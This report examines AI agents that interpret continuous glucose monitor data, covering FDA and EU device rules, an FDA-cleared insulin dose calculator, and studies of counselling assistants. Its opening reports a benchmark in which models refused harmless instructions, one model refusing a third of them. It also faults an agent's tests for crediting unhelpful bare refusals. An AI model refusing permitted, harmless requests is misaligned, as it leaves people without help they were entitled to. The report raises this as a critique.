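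*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that 72 models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. How often a model broke safety rules had almost no correlation with how often it refused harmless instructions, so a model can be careful about harmful requests without declining many harmless ones.

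None of these benchmarks covers glucose data. CGM-Agent's gatekeeper rarely over-refused in testing, but the test counted every refusal of an unanswerable question as a success, including a bare "I can't help with that" to someone who could have received a useful summary.

Zhang and colleagues also measure "safe completion", the share of replies that acknowledge the risks and still provide substantive, accurate information. For a glucose agent, an evaluator could give credit to a reply that withholds a dose, gives the true reason and offers the relevant readings. The evaluator could score emergencies separately and fail any reply that puts a scope notice before urgent help.

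## What would it take for an agent to answer treatment questions?

In the United States, software can lawfully tell a patient how much insulin to take if its maker designs it for that purpose and the FDA reviews it. The FDA has already cleared dose calculators for patients. But an agent that declines every dosing question may still need FDA oversight, because US device rules also cover some analysis of glucose data.

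### Four criteria in US device law

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet four criteria to qualify.

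| Criterion | Does a CGM agent for patients meet it? |
|---|---|
| It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body | No, because it analyses repeated sensor readings |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines | Not for the sensor readings, which the FDA doesn't count as medical information |
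| It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional | No, because its user is a patient |
| It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software | No, because no professional is involved |

The FDA defines a "pattern" as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, such as CGM readings. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information instead, though the agency accepts that there is a continuum between the two. It also counts five consecutive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern, so two weeks of CGM data clearly qualifies.

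Two of the guidance's examples of device software concern diabetes. One program analyses CGM output every 30 minutes to detect possible low glucose and notifies the patient's health professional. It fails the first two criteria because it analyses a pattern, and the other criteria because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports urgent decisions.

The other example is a bolus calculator for patients, which uses carbohydrate intake, glucose before the meal and expected physical activity. The FDA counts it as a device because it isn't for health professionals and it supports urgent decisions. A calculator that needs only one glucose reading can therefore be a device, even without CGM data. In the FDA webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the agency no longer considers urgency under the third criterion but still does under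 the fourth.

By contrast, software can qualify for the exemption if it uses laboratory glucose results and a prediabetes diagnosis to give a clinician a list of next steps. CGM-Agent would not qualify even if it sent its results to a clinician instead of the patient, because it would still be analysing a pattern.

### Why declining dosing questions isn't enough

The FDA regards the low-glucose detector as a device even though it doesn't recommend treatment, so a CGM agent can't avoid device rules just by declining dosing questions. An agent that fails the criteria doesn't qualify for this exemption, but it counts as a device only if it also has a medical purpose. A company that sold an agent to help people with diabetes review their glucose control would find it hard to deny that the agent had one.

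Declining treatment questions does affect how strictly the FDA intends to apply the rules. The agency's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) describes low-risk software for which it practises "enforcement discretion", meaning that it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements. This includes software that helps patients manage a condition "without providing specific treatment or treatment suggestions". An agent that recommended doses would no longer qualify.

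The table matches possible functions of a glucose agent with the closest examples in FDA documents. The matches are interpretations, not FDA rulings.

| What the agent does | Closest FDA example | FDA position |
|---|---|---|
| Records glucose to share with a clinician | Logging blood glucose from a device | Not a device |
| Suggests questions for the next appointment | Helping patients ask their physician appropriate questions | Not a device |
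| Lists a drug's side effects and interactions | A safety report based on a patient's diagnosis and current drugs | Enforcement discretion |
| Reminds the user of a dose their clinician has already set | Prompts to follow a fixed medication schedule | Enforcement discretion |
| Warns that glucose is outside a set range | Analysing glucose monitor readings and alerting the user | Regulated |
| Calculates a mealtime dose | The patient's bolus calculator | Regulated |

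Time in range, the agent's most typical output, is hard to place in this table. The FDA lists "historical trending and comparison of vital signs" among the functions it doesn't intend to regulate, but its examples are temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate. It also lists software that analyses patient-specific data from medical devices among the functions it does regulate. A percentage calculated from CGM readings resembles both. A company planning to sell such an agent would be wise to ask the FDA about this before launch.

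CGM-Agent is a research system. The FDA does not consider people device manufacturers if they make an app solely for research and don't market it, although studies with human participants can have separate requirements.

The FDA's categories also divide questions that the CGM-Agent benchmark groups as medication consultation. A list of Mounjaro's side effects would probably fall under enforcement discretion, while a new insulin-to-carb ratio for a particular user would be a treatment recommendation. A developer could therefore add a reliable drug reference without meeting the requirements for a dose calculator. The agent would have to give only general information, since advising a user who had started Mounjaro to take less insulin would be a treatment suggestion.

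Adding the recommended emergency check for low readings could bring an agent under closer oversight. A checklist of symptoms that advises the user when to consult a professional falls under enforcement discretion, but an alert about a low reading is a regulated function. Leaving the check out to avoid a review would make the agent less safe.

### Wellness products and consumer assistants

Calling the agent a wellness product would probably not allow it to answer treatment questions. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) applies only to low-risk products that promote general health or healthy habits. It excludes CGM systems and any product whose outputs are intended for treatment decisions, including medication doses. A product also loses wellness status if its interface refers to diagnostic thresholds or gives treatment guidance.

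A wearable that estimates glucose without piercing the skin can still be a wellness product if, among other conditions, it doesn't guide medical care and its maker has validated any values that look like clinical ones. The guidance describes another wearable that measures glucose with tiny needles to show people without diabetes how they respond to food. Its purpose counts as wellness, but it isn't low risk because the needles penetrate the skin.

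Software that promotes sleep, a balanced diet and a healthy weight can make claims about living well with type 2 diabetes. An agent that compares a person's glucose with the goal of 70% time in range goes further, because that goal is meant to guide diabetes care.

Commercial products already offer some interpretation of glucose data. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, a study of a counselling assistant by researchers at University College London (UCL), describes two of them. Dexcom Clarity reports patterns, trends and statistics, and according to the UCL study, reports in Abbott's LibreView may include medication and lifestyle considerations for review. Abbott's partnership with Google, from August 2026, pairs CGM data with AI guidance. The wording of any such product's guidance matters under the FDA's categories, because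 a suggestion to walk after dinner is lifestyle coaching, while a suggestion to take an extra unit of insulin is treatment advice.

General chatbots may face less scrutiny than a specialised glucose agent. As FDA commissioner, Marty Makary told Fox News in January 2026 that the agency would guard against major safety concerns but would not try to shut down tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT, over one inaccurate result (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). His interview remarks are not a rule, but they suggest an awkward outcome in which a glucose agent that declines dosing questions needs a review while a general chatbot that answers them does not.

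### The EU's rule for medical software

The European Union also starts with the maker's intended purpose, but then classifies medical software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Under Rule 11 of its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess products in all three classes.

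On this wording, a time-in-range report that informs treatment would be at least class IIa. An insulin dose calculator would belong in a higher class, because a large overdose can kill. As in the United States, an agent that declined to name doses could still be a medical device, but its remaining functions would probably carry less risk.

### An insulin calculator that the FDA cleared

The FDA cleared Welldoc's BlueStar CGM insulin dose calculator on 11 August 2023, almost 11 months after receiving the application. The software calculates doses of fast-acting insulin for adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes, and patients need a prescription to use it.

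The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists what the calculator uses and where each item comes from:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Current glucose and how fast it is changing | A compatible CGM |
| Carbohydrate, exercise and, optionally, insulin already taken | The patient or a caregiver |
| Carbohydrate ratio, correction factor and target glucose | A health professional, though the patient can edit them |
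| How long insulin keeps working | A health professional, and the patient can't edit it |

The sensor supplies only the glucose level and trend, so a calculator with access to CGM data still needs people to supply most of the information that CGM-Agent lacks. The calculator also can't use a fingerstick reading if the sensor fails, so the app has a separate one that can.

The calculator estimates insulin on board from the doses the patient has logged. If the patient forgets to log an injection, the calculator can't subtract it. Prescription status and clinician-set values reduce some risks but don't solve the problem of unlogged doses.

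Welldoc tested the calculator in 27 adults who already used a CGM and took both long-acting and short-acting insulin. They used the calculator for 30 days, and the investigator reviewed their glucose data after the first week to see whether the settings needed changing. The table compares those 30 days with the previous 30.

| Glucose range (mg/dL) | Time before | Time with the calculator |
|---|---|---|
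| 70 to 180 | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Below 70 | 0.98% | 0.79% |
| Below 54 | 0.18% | 0.12% |
| Above 180 | 32.15% | 30.41% |
| 250 or higher | 5.85% | 6.27% |
| 300 or higher | 1.30% | 1.66% |

Time in range rose by 1.9 percentage points, or about 27 minutes a day, and time at very high glucose also rose slightly. The study had no control group, so it can't show that the calculator caused either change. It is better evidence that glucose control didn't get much worse than that it improved. The participants spent less than 1% of their time below 70 mg/dL at the start, well within the usual 4% limit, so the results are weak evidence about people who often have lows.

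The FDA summary records 13 episodes of hypoglycaemia, one of which the investigator attributed to a wrong carbohydrate estimate. It also records one serious adverse event due to use of the device. One event among 27 people is a rate of 3.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 19%. That range is too wide to show how safe the calculator would be for thousands of users.

Other tests covered situations that a small study would miss. Welldoc simulated possible combinations of inputs, including physiologically improbable ones, and ran a simulated trial on virtual patients. The simulations allowed for sensor errors in both glucose level and trend. A separate evaluation tested whether intended users could carry out the critical tasks.

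The FDA concluded that the calculator was "substantially equivalent" to the Omnipod 5 SmartBolus Calculator, which it had cleared earlier. Substantial equivalence doesn't require proof that patients do better with the new calculator than without one.

### Could a language model meet the same requirements?

The US regulation for software that recommends insulin adjustments from CGM data doesn't specify how the software must work. According to its text, as reproduced by Innolitics, the maker has to:

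- describe every required input, including how much data the software needs and over what period
- describe every type of recommendation and how the software produces it
- provide robust data showing that the recommendations are clinically valid and that users understand them
- reduce dosing errors, and limit the risk from any that remain to a clinically acceptable level.

The software must not be intended for automated insulin dosing, and its labelling has to name the insulins that are compatible with it.

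These requirements suit a fixed formula. A developer can test a calculator on thousands of combinations of glucose, carbohydrate and insulin on board, and the same inputs always give the same dose. A language model accepts any sentence and can word its reply in countless ways. It may also give different answers to the same question, so describing and testing every type of recommendation would be much harder.

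A more practical design would keep the dose calculation out of the language model, as CGM-Agent already does with averages. The model would collect the inputs and explain the result, while a reviewed calculator worked out the dose. Ordinary code would insert the dose into the reply, so the model couldn't change it.

The model could still pass the wrong inputs to the calculator. "I took 4 at 2" probably means 4 units at two o'clock, but a model could read it as 2 units at four o'clock. The agent should show the inputs and ask the user to confirm them before the calculator runs. This won't catch every mistake, because someone with high glucose who is in a hurry to eat may tap "confirm" without checking. The FDA warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a suggestion from software, which increases when a decision is urgent.

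Clearance for the calculator alone also wouldn't show that the combination was safe. In the evaluation of BlueStar, people used the product's own screens. A developer who replaced those screens with a conversation would need to test whether people still entered the right amounts of carbohydrate, insulin and exercise.

### Answering medication questions without changing doses

An agent can discuss treatment without recommending doses, as the UCL assistant does. Like CGM-Agent, the UCL assistant receives metrics that ordinary code has calculated. It also receives plots of the glucose data, a description of the patient and two short passages from its reference collection.

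The study's six clinicians also wrote their own answers to the questions about the 12 invented patients. This produced 144 pairs of answers, 24 of them about medication and treatment. Three clinicians then rated each answer from 1 to 5 without being told who had written it, and nobody rated their own.

| Quality | Assistant | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 4.40 | 3.84 |
| Agreement with guidelines | 4.31 | 3.82 |
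| Actionability | 4.42 | 3.43 |
| Personalisation | 4.25 | 3.38 |
| Clarity | 4.44 | 3.73 |
| Empathy | 4.37 | 3.30 |
| Overall | 4.37 | 3.58 |

The assistant led by 0.91 points on medication questions, compared with 0.78 overall. Although it had to avoid recommending dose changes, clinicians rated its answers as more actionable than their colleagues', which suggests that a reply can offer useful next steps without naming a dose.

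The comparison probably favoured the assistant. Its answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' averaged 73, although the researchers had suggested 150 to 250. In the study's analysis, length did not explain the difference in overall ratings. But the two or three sentences a busy specialist writes for an invented patient may not show how well they would counsel a real one.

Hiding the source from raters also worked poorly. When they made a definite guess, they identified the source correctly 87.5% of the time, so their opinions of AI could have influenced their scores. They agreed least about clinical accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, reliability was 0.09 for a single accuracy rating and 0.22 for the average of three. The accuracy result is therefore much less certain than the narrow confidence intervals around the average scores might suggest.

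Raters flagged a safety concern in about 10% of ratings for both groups, with three major concerns in each. Besides the comments about eligibility for GLP-1 drugs, two comments on the assistant's answers were about how to take acarbose, a diabetes tablet. An instruction to avoid dose adjustments therefore doesn't remove every risk from answers about medication.

The researchers conclude that the assistant may help with education and preparing for appointments, but that the study does not show that it is suitable for adjusting medication or for unsupervised use. No patient used the assistant, so the study also can't show whether people would understand its answers or change their insulin after reading them.

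### Testing a wider range of help

DM-Bench covers far more situations than 12 invented patients can. It has 360,600 questions based on a month of glucose readings and behaviour logs from each of 15,000 people. Some had type 1 or type 2 diabetes, and the rest had prediabetes or used a sensor for general health. Its seven task types range from interpreting glucose readings to making complex decisions and long-term plans.

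The benchmark scores answers for accuracy, safety, clarity, actionability and groundedness (how well the supplied data support the answer). None of the eight models tested was best on every measure, so a developer can't assume that the model with the highest average score is also the safest.

This variety is a good reason to test agents on more than averages and refusals. Many people want help connecting their glucose with meals or exercise, and an agent that declined all such questions would be safe but not very useful. The separate scores also matter for treatment questions, because an answer like "take 3 more units" is clear and actionable even when it is dangerous. A high score would still be evidence only about the written answers, not about what happens when patients follow them.

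### Checking recent insulin before advising a correction

Healey and colleagues' recommendation to verify recent insulin first points to a design between declining every dosing question and answering freely. The improvement in their tests when prompts mentioned a recent bolus gives some reason to expect it to help. An agent could apply the idea in four steps:

1. It checks for signs of an emergency, so that questions about insulin don't delay urgent care.
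2. It asks when the person last took rapid-acting insulin, how much they took, and whether anyone else could have given them a dose. If they have connected a pump, it compares their answer with the pump's record.
3. If the answer is missing or conflicts with the record, it gives no correction dose and refers the person to their care plan or diabetes team.
4. If the information is complete, it passes the confirmed values to a reviewed calculator that uses settings from the person's clinician.

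The last step is necessary because recent insulin is only one part of the calculation. Under the FDA's guidance, this version would be a device because it recommends treatment to a patient.

If an agent asks about recent insulin but doesn't verify the answer, a small error in the timing of a dose can lead it to recommend far too much. Suppose a person has a glucose of 250 mg/dL, a target of 120 and a sensitivity of 50 mg/dL per unit, and insulin wears off in a straight line over 4 hours. If they took 4 units 2 hours ago, 2 are still active, and the formula gives a correction of 130 ÷ 50 − 2 = 0.6 units. If they mistakenly say they took the dose 3.5 hours ago, only 0.5 units appear to be active, and the correction becomes 2.1 units. The extra 1.5 units would take them 75 mg/dL below their target, to 45.

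Developers could measure this problem by asking pump users about their last dose and comparing their answers with the pump's record. They would need to do this on ordinary days, when people are tired or distracted, and include parents who share a child's care. People who inject insulin have no pump record, so they would need a separate study.

The agent also has to follow its own steps when a user resists them. Tests should include people who don't know when they last took insulin, change their answer or insist on a number. If an agent handled 99 independent cases without a mistake, a developer could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would take almost 3,000 cases without a mistake. Minor rewordings of the same question wouldn't count as independent cases.

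Researchers should count cases where the agent wrongly withholds insulin as well as cases where it recommends an unsafe dose. The test cases therefore need to include people who should take insulin, people who should wait and people who need emergency care.

A trial with patients would then have to compare the agent with what they already use, such as a written care plan or a pump's calculator. It would need to be much larger than the BlueStar study, which covered 27 people for 30 days, or 810 person-days. If an agent caused one severe low in every 5,000 person-days, there would be an 85% chance that none occurred in a study of that size. At that rate, it would cause 200 severe lows a day among a million daily users.
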